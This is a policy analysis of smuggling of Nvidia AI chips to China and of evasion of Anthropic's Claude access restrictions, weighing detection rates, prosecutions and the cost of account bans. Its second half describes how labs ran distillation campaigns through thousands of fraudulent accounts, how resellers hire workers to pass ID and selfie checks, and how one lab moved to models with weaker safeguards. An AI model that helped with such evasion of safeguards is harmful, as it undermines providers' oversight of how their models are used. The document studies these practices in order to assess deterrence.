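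Almost none of this research applies to government-backed buyers, whom American courts can't reach. Being named by the US government may not hurt the standing of a Chinese laboratory's managers at home, and could even improve it. The buyer may also want the chips for reasons that have little to do with profit, so a fine based on the sale price might not deter it. Ordinary deterrence therefore has to target the firms that supply such a buyer.

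## How much chip smuggling is caught, and what happens to those caught

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, is the most detailed attempt to measure chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 16%, partly because it counted fewer smuggled chips and partly because it included in the total the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch leaves out.

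### Two counts of the same chips

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain and then sell them to buyers in China. Epoch therefore estimates the size of the trade in two ways, from cases of diversion and from the resale market.

Epoch used indictments and news reports to list 12 alleged schemes from 2024 and 2025, which together cover about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro case, with about 141,000, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, account for almost 90% of that total. The evidence on Megaspeed is much weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, so Epoch allows for anything from none to all of them having gone there.

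Epoch then lowers the total, because some allegations are probably false and some chips never arrived, and raises it to account for undiscovered schemes. A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100e. If 80% of the allegations by reporters and prosecutors are accurate, that leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all diversion has been discovered, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000. Epoch's own estimate, from a simulation like ChinaTalk's, has a median of 530,000.

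The second count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

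Epoch averages the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count. The result is still closer to the resale count because both distributions have a long upper tail, so averaging them raises the median.

### The assumption that a quarter comes to light

Epoch estimates the share of diversion that is detected rather than measuring it. It bases the estimate partly on research on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It considers both more similar to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. But the Danish tax experiment found that evasion was rare when a third party had reported the income and common otherwise, so a single rate for tax evasion leaves out a lot of variation.

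Epoch also states the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 10% would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100e, 60% would mean 255,000 and 80% would mean 191,000. The discrepancy therefore affects the low end of the smuggling estimate but barely changes the median.

The resale count offers a partial check, because it doesn't use the detection rate. If 153,000 H100e have been discovered and the market handled 700,000, the detection rate is 22%, close to what Epoch assumed. But the resale range is wide enough to fit any rate from 7% to 66%.

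The 25% figure, if right, is the share of diverted compute that becomes public, including through newspapers, rather than the chance that a smuggler is punished. For example, Epoch counts Megaspeed's missing chips as detected, although no prosecutor appears to have charged the company.

A rate measured in compute also depends heavily on the largest schemes. Suppose one smuggler moves 100,000 chips and 100 others move 1,000 each. If investigators expose only the largest smuggler, they have detected half of the smuggled chips but missed 99% of the smugglers.

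Smuggling is also often discovered late. Epoch notes that it is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. By the time those shipments are discovered, the chips are in China and the smuggler has been paid.

Six of Epoch's 12 entries appear to have led to criminal charges, assuming two of them refer to the $390 million worth of servers over which Singapore charged three people in 2025. Those six account for about 57% of the alleged compute, and the Supermicro case makes up nearly all of that share. Multiplying 57% by the 25% detection rate suggests that prosecutors have charged schemes responsible for about 14% of smuggled compute.

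### Estimates that borrow from each other

Epoch's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS median of about 140,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent, because Epoch modelled its resale count on the CNAS work by Grunewald and Fist. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS estimate, so if the CNAS assumptions about dealers are wrong, all three estimates are affected.

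The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips. For 2025, Epoch's median is 480,000 H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's is 312,000. Epoch's figure is higher mainly because Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist consider this figure unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips that don't exist or that another dealer is also offering.

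### What customs records add

Trade records offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on reporters finding dealers. In a September 2026 analysis summarised on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this because smugglers have good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

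At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. It would buy fewer if the importers declared the higher price that smuggled chips fetch in China. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, since two countries may classify the same equipment differently, or one may leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. Epoch describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, which seems about right.

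Far less smuggling appears in records that name the chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Most smugglers presumably leave the names of banned chips off customs forms, so these figures are closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

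Seizures are even smaller relative to the trade. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). On 15 October they found 30 more, and they suspect the same network was responsible (The Straits Times, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). If so, losing the first shipment didn't stop the smugglers from trying again.

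The officers link at least five seizures to that network, worth a little over 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) in total. The gap in the trade records averages $1.6 billion a year. If the whole gap is smuggling and all five seizures happened within a year, they amount to about 1.5% of a year's smuggling by value, though customs may have seized other shipments.

### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors say the defendants, including Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that the Southeast Asian company was OBON, in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem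 is getting worse*.

The size of the orders drew the attention of Supermicro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants then allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space. In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, which prosecutors say were dummies.

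A Commerce Department inspection followed in December. Security cameras had filmed Willy Sun, a broker, preparing dummy servers for the visit, and prosecutors say Sun then posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspector's questions. Prosecutors filed charges three months later. It is unclear whether the inspector was already suspicious, but the attempted deception gave prosecutors some of their best evidence.

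Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed much earlier that OBON couldn't house so many servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign, and that buying servers can help a young company raise money for data centre space. That explanation is possible for one order but less convincing for $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea agreement, dated 12 November 2026, requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony on request (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Steven Chang, is in Taiwan and remains at large.

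### Operation Gatekeeper

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and the company Hao Global exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says more than $50 million of the funding came from China. According to court documents obtained by CyberScoop, the total was more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 that reached China.

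Investigators seized over $50 million worth of chips and arrested Hsu in May 2025, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. Unusually, they acted while the scheme was still running. Federal agents also detained a shipment connected to two other defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and prosecutors allege that Yuan discussed inventing a story to get it released. The authorities have not explained what first led them to the group.

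Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. The local US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

### Greg Lui and the Taiwanese case

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors say he sold them to buyers including the Chinese government while claiming the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment relies on bank records and emails. One purchase order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million. Soon after they arrived in Kuala Lumpur, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

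A government official therefore seems to have known about part of the scheme long before the arrest. The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The delay lasted about two years or more, either because American investigators received that email late or because they took a long time to build a case around it. Epoch's list, compiled in April, doesn't include Lui. If all the servers resembled those 27 and held the usual eight chips each, the scheme moved about 8,500 H100s. Adding a case of that size means the known share of smuggling is still growing.

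The Taiwanese case concerns newer hardware. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. It is unclear from press reports when the scheme began or how investigators found it. But Nvidia announced the B300 only in March 2025, so the charges came at most 17 months after the first alleged offence.

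| Case | Alleged scheme began | First arrest or charge | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor | 2023 | November 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| Greg Lui | 2023 | September 2026 | About 3 years |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Supermicro associates | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months |
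| Taiwanese B300 servers | March 2025 or later | August 2026 | 17 months or less |

Janford Realtor, a Florida company that posed as a real estate agency, ran a much smaller operation. It exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

The table includes only schemes the authorities have found, so it probably understates the usual delay. For example, a smuggler who started in 2024 but won't be charged until 2028 isn't in it yet.

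### The sentences so far

By 1 December 2026, American prosecutors had charged 14 people in five chip-smuggling cases, according to EconoTimes. Some had pleaded guilty, and in one case a court had excluded key evidence. Very few sentences are public.

The clearest example is from 12 June 2026, when a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). It isn't certain that this was the ALX Solutions case, in which the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in the same district. The sentence is about 5% of the 20-year maximum for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. The extra day probably helps the prisoner, because federal prisoners serving more than a year can earn up to 54 days off per year for good conduct.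 That would reduce the time served to about ten months.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026, but the outcome doesn't appear to be public. If the court imposed a heavy sentence, few brokers will have heard of it, so it can't have deterred many.

Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, almost four years after the alleged scheme began. A penalty that far away matters nearly two-thirds less than an immediate one to someone who discounts the future by 30% a year, as in the earlier example.

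One prison sentence is weak evidence of what courts will do. People who plead guilty or cooperate usually get less time, and the organisers of a scheme worth billions should expect more. But a broker who looks up what has happened to chip smugglers so far will find a term much closer to one year than to 20.

### Whether smuggling pays

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys at the manufacturer's price therefore makes a profit of 50% to 100%, before paying for shipping, shell companies and helpers. How likely getting caught must be to wipe out that profit depends on how much a smuggler loses when caught.

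| What happens to a smuggler who is caught | Break-even chance at 1.5 times the price | Break-even chance at 2 times the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loses the chips | 33% | 50% |
| Keeps the profit but pays a fine of 200 | 25% | 50% |
| Loses the chips and pays a fine of 200 | 14% | 25% |

The fine of 200 is the maximum civil penalty, which is twice the value of the transaction, assuming that value is the purchase price. With the lower markup, the last row matches the evader in the running example, who gains 50 or loses 300.

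Malaysian customs seem to seize far less than the 33% needed to make smuggling unprofitable through the loss of chips alone. The best available starting point for estimating the chance of punishment is the 14% of smuggled compute that belongs to schemes prosecutors have charged. If half of those charged are eventually punished, which is a guess, the chance is about 7%, and smuggling is profitable on average in every row of the table. To make it unprofitable, smugglers who are punished would have to lose, in total, more than six times the cost of the chips at the lower markup and about 13 times at the higher one.

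Markups vary, though. In one deal on Epoch's list, a broker called Mike resold servers worth $180 million for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. If punishment meant losing the chips and paying a full fine, that deal would break even at a 9% chance of being punished. After expenses, a cautious broker might have turned it down. In another deal, Leslie Zhou roughly doubled the price of $50 million worth of servers, which would leave plenty of profit.

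Smugglers may also be unable to pay the fines in the table. The US attorney in the Gatekeeper case described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets".

Prison is hard to include in this calculation, but a 7% chance of a year and a day amounts to an expected sentence of 26 days, and a 7% chance of the 20-year maximum amounts to about 17 months. Many people would accept an expected 26 days in prison for several million dollars, but far fewer would accept 17 months. Longer sentences could therefore deter more organisers within reach of American courts, even if raising the statutory maximum would not.

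These figures are averages over compute, and individual smugglers face different odds. A large scheme attracts auditors and leaves many records, as the Supermicro case did. A dealer who moves a few dozen chips a month probably faces a risk well below 7%, and a dealer who stays in China faces almost no risk from American courts.

### Whether smuggling has fallen since the prosecutions of 2026

Epoch thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce diversion, but it is too early to tell whether it has. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, before the Supermicro charges, and no comparable estimate for 2026 seems to exist.

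Most of the evidence that has emerged since then concerns older shipments. In late November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 banned Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre had come from its factory, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The serial numbers led to a Malaysian customer who had received the rack as a sample in late 2025 and had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The discovery shows that a signed promise is weak protection, but it is not evidence of smuggling after March 2026. The more recent seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport show that some smugglers have carried on, though more seizures could mean either more smuggling or more inspections.

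Rule changes also make it hard to isolate the effect of prosecutions, because smuggling responds quickly to what buyers can get legally. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20, and demand on the grey market appeared to drop once that ban ended.

The US government announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200 to China, and American companies have been able to apply for licences since January 2026. The Justice Department made Operation Gatekeeper public on the day of the announcement, and many of the chips in that case were H200s, as The Wire China pointed out. Lawful sales should reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but the conditions on those sales have made shipments difficult to approve, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still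 Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, and the more powerful Blackwell chips remain banned. Beijing discourages purchases of American chips but has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

The November rules' limits on renting abroad make smuggling more tempting, but Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so smugglers there will have fewer chips to divert. If smuggling falls this winter, either a shortage of chips or fear of prosecution could be the cause.

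The easiest way to find out more would be to repeat Epoch's comparison of customs records with 2026 data. If the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures narrowed between March and November, after the Supermicro charges but before the new licensing rules, deterrence would be a more plausible explanation. Researchers would also have to check Thailand, Vietnam and other neighbours, because smugglers may have changed routes instead.

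## Whether account bans and identity checks deter

When Anthropic catches someone using Claude from China, it closes the account, and the user can buy another for about $200. A chip smuggler caught by customs can lose a shipment worth millions of dollars. Bans could still deter people if accounts were banned so often that replacing them became too expensive or annoying. Some buyers seem close to that point, but the large distillers apparently aren't.

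### How the access rules tightened

Anthropic began by blocking countries. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), a new customer needs a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. None of these proves where the customer is. In April 2026 Singapore had the highest Claude use per person of any country, probably in part because many users in China appear to be in Singapore.

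In September 2025 Anthropic also barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. The rule probably had the most effect on companies that had been paying openly, since a company that hides its owner can keep its access until somebody investigates.

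In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) reproduces its help page, which said the checks were for "a few use cases". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July provides for such checks on consumer plans but doesn't apply to business customers. That looks like a gap, because distillers send many requests through business accounts and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic checks some of these customers in other ways, and in February it had already tightened verification for start-ups, security researchers and educational accounts, the routes fraudsters used most.

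The regional policy of November 2026 applies to a company's staff wherever they work and also covers Claude models accessed through cloud platforms and authorised intermediaries. According to Vedomosti, it clarifies earlier restrictions more than it adds new ones. The Russian technology site The Geek points out that Russian citizenship alone is no reason for a ban. A Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local firm may use Claude. A passport is therefore weak evidence of a violation, because the policy depends on where the user is and who owns the user's employer, not on nationality.

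OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia either, but it and Google are less strict than Anthropic about Chinese-owned companies abroad, as the purchases in Singapore showed.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, and called this the largest distillation attack it knew of.

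Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven laboratories and gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
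| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two laboratories were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without disclosing who owns it, probably to collect customers' conversations for training.

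Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. Warnings and threats of bans can't deter customers who don't know they are using Claude.

In September, Anthropic again named all three laboratories it had named in February, so if its accusations are right, the first round of bans and publicity didn't stop them. The totals are harder to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold, but Anthropic had improved its detection between the two, which may explain part of the increase.

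These accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own records. In February the company matched technical data from requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed some of its findings, but outsiders can't check the logs. On 8 September three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, five of which Anthropic has also accused.

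China's Commerce Ministry replied to the agencies the next day, calling the charge baseless and describing distillation as a common, neutral technique that American developers also use on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The reply came a day before Anthropic's report, so it doesn't address the report's details. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' accusations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

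Chinese state media had defended Alibaba in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian and the ministry mostly defend distillation itself and say little about the false accounts.

After the September report, a Chinese regulator summoned all seven companies, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The reason is unclear. Anthropic says the relayed requests included Chinese police work and surveillance footage from outside military sites. Beijing may care more about such data reaching an American company than about a broken contract, in which case the laboratories may have more to fear from their own government than from Anthropic.

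### Finding a network and losing it again

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Accounts in a network may also share payment methods or become active at the same times. Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little, so Anthropic now tries to trace them to an organisation and act against the whole network.

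Even banning accounts together may not achieve much. When Anthropic closed the first pool of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the laboratories buy access from the same suppliers. Closing one supplier's accounts can therefore disrupt several laboratories at once, but a supplier with several customers can afford spare accounts.

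In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. Many people who used the network therefore had nothing to do with distillation.

Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

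### The resale market

Students, programmers and hobbyists who buy cheap access to Claude usually get it from a transfer station, a reseller's server that passes their requests to Anthropic as if they came from a permitted customer. Qian describes a supply chain of separate businesses behind these stations. Some collect accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment methods, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one business, its suppliers and customers can deal with another.

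Stations commonly charge 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text providers bill for. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is an 85% discount, within the usual range of 70 to 90%. Stations partly fund the discount by selling customers' conversations and secretly substituting cheaper models.

Start-ups and other professional users also choose stations because they are more stable than private accounts, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. The operator replaces banned accounts and spreads the cost over all its customers, who may not notice a ban.

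Estimates of the market's size are poor. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a claim that tens of thousands of businesses in China resell AI access, but it got the claim through at least one other news outlet. China's rules may keep these businesses small. Running an unregistered station is illegal there. Small operators usually escape punishment, but Qian notes that the risk grows with the business.

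Resellers get past identity checks by hiring real people to verify accounts, because a live selfie that matches an official document is hard to fake. In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an investigation by the Hong Kong journalist Francis Cheng into Chinese resellers who recruit Indonesians to open and verify accounts. One worker earned about $1 for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card that the brokers supplied. In another scheme each job paid about $3, with a little under $2 going to the worker and the rest to the recruiter. The recruiter, a university student, had signed up about 20 people and didn't know who would use the accounts.

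The resellers drew on an existing workforce. Brokers had already been paying people to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and one told Cheng that it was mostly "the same people overseas doing the work". Other AI companies that introduce selfie checks will probably face the same brokers.

### What a ban costs the evader

For someone who always replaces a banned account, a ban is a running cost. Let S be the monthly subscription, b the average number of bans a month and R the cost of replacing an account. The monthly price of access is then

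S + bR.

Cheng found a shop that in late November charged $180 a month for Claude Max, the subscription for heavy users, plus a one-off $20 for the identity check. If the shop gives no refunds, a buyer whose account fails at a random point in the month loses half the monthly fee on average, or $90, and pays $20 for another check, so R is $110. Nobody has published data on how long these accounts last, so the lifetimes in the table are assumptions.

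| Average life of an account | Bans per month | Monthly price of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never banned | 0 | $180 |
| Six months | 1/6 | $198 |
| Two months | 1/2 | $235 |
| One month | 1 | $290 |
| Two weeks | 2 | $400 |

The identity check hardly matters if bans are rare. Replacing a check costs $20, which adds about $3 a month when accounts last six months but $40 a month when they last two weeks. Checks and bans therefore work much better together than either does alone. Making Indonesian workers harder to recruit wouldn't change the price much, because they get less than $2 of the $20, and brokers could double the workers' pay and still make a large profit.

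Whether $400 a month is too much depends on how much Claude is worth to the buyer. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company with four employees, told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven Max accounts. Seven accounts that each lasted two weeks would cost him $2,800 a month. Liu said that some of his problems would stump even a programmer earning about $7,500 a month. He would spend that much on Claude only if each account lasted less than six days and he had to buy 37 or 38 a month.

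Bans deter buyers with good alternatives far more easily than buyers who need Claude in particular. If another company's model is nearly as good, the relevant comparison is with Claude's advantage over that model, not with a programmer's salary. Suppose Claude does work worth $7,500 a month to Liu, and a rival at the same subscription price does 95% as well. Claude's advantage is then worth $375 a month. With seven accounts, one ban per account every two months would cost $385 a month, enough to make Liu switch.

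A distiller spreads the cost of a lost account over much heavier use. The campaigns disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a $110 loss on each account would add about 16 cents per exchange. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. If each account lasted a week at that pace, the added cost would fall below 2 cents per exchange. On these assumptions, bans would have added about $3 million to $25 million to the cost of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. A company of Alibaba's size can treat that as a price, as the parents in Haifa treated the day-care fine. The cost may be lower still, because some networks use stolen payment cards.

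### Buyers who are giving up, and sellers who aren't

Liu has lost nearly 20 accounts, and for a while he bought another each time. Then, in November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Claude had failed to find out why a customer's account lost its paid features, but Gemini traced the problem to the customer's own attempt to attack Liu's service. Liu has since added three Gemini accounts, and says that if he loses another Claude account he might spend the money on Gemini instead. The bans made him more willing to leave, but he tolerated them until a rival product seemed good enough.

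Dishonest sellers probably put off some buyers too. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid about $190 for a Max account after Anthropic had banned two of his. Someone changed the password to the linked Google account before he tried to sign in, and he never reached Claude. The seller offered a refund after Shen complained publicly, but Shen still hadn't received it when Cheng wrote. Another seller warns customers that Anthropic may ban an account immediately after it passes the identity check, and that they won't get their money back. Buyers in this market can't easily sue, so they risk losing their money, which the table above doesn't account for.

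The sellers don't seem short of accounts. On 8 November an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. A price-tracking site showed 17 of the offers in stock, starting at 65 yuan (about $10). Prices would probably be higher if the checks had cut off the supply of willing workers.

A wave of bans in Hong Kong at the start of October had a similarly mixed effect. The bans hit people using Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Some hurried to back up their data, while others exchanged advice on avoiding the next ban, according to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that many users in Russia are moving to OpenAI, which doesn't officially serve them either.

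If Liu moves to Gemini and Russian users move to ChatGPT, the bans will have protected Claude but not kept American AI out of China or Russia. Bans would deter more people if American AI companies applied similar rules and shared what they know about resellers. Anthropic says it already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies.

### Lawful users who lose their accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the company's figure for the previous six months, which is quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*. These totals cover every kind of violation, including fraud and harmful use, so they don't show how many accounts were banned because of their location.

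| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic therefore admits to about 42,000 mistaken bans in six months. If bans were mistaken as often among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone with a batch of false accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent customers presumably give up without appealing, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that its bans have become less accurate or that its reviewers have become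 more lenient.

Some wrongly banned users may be foreigners whose passports drew suspicion. A Russian living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote on Reddit that Anthropic suspended his account immediately after he verified his identity with a Russian passport. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов* relayed the story, but nobody has confirmed it or established the reason for the ban. The ban would have been correct under Anthropic's rules if he worked for a Russian company, but otherwise it would contradict the principle that citizenship alone is not a reason for a ban.

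Other complaints are hard to judge. One user, writing in AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, always connected through the same Finnish internet address and paid with an Uzbek bank card, both from supported countries. Anthropic closed the account on 1 October for "unusual activity" and rejected the appeal within three days without explaining what was unusual. But a Finnish address doesn't prove that the user was in Finland, so Anthropic may have been right to close the account.

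Most of the users banned in Hong Kong and Russia apparently broke the location rules, but nobody has accused them of distillation. Inc. Russia describes customers with a $200-a-month subscription who had connected from one foreign address for more than a year. Two managers at the Russian technology companies Yandex and Sber also published their ban notices, and the policy would exclude them anywhere because their employers are Russian. Someone who uses the same account for a year is easier to find than a reseller who keeps changing accounts. Anthropic can therefore close many accounts without removing much of the distillation it worries about most.

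A ban also hurts an honest customer more than a reseller, who expects to lose accounts and keeps spares. An honest customer usually has one account, may lose access mid-project, and can't open a replacement without breaking the rules.

### The figures that would settle it

Anthropic could settle much of this with data it already has. The most useful figure would be how long resellers' accounts last before a ban, averaged separately for accounts that passed an identity check and accounts that never faced one. A drop in the average from six months to two weeks after April 2026 would mean that the checks and bans together roughly doubled the price of access, while an average still at six months would mean they barely changed it.

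Resellers could also use these averages to plan how many spare accounts to buy, so Anthropic could publish them after a six-month delay or give them to an outside auditor.

Researchers can follow resale prices without Anthropic's help, because at least one Chinese-language site already tracks them. They could record the price of a verified account each week to see whether it rose after a wave of bans and how long any increase lasted. They would have to allow for other events that affect demand. For example, Gemini 4 Neon came out seven weeks after the October bans, and any resulting fall in demand for Claude would lower resale prices even if the bans had made accounts scarcer.

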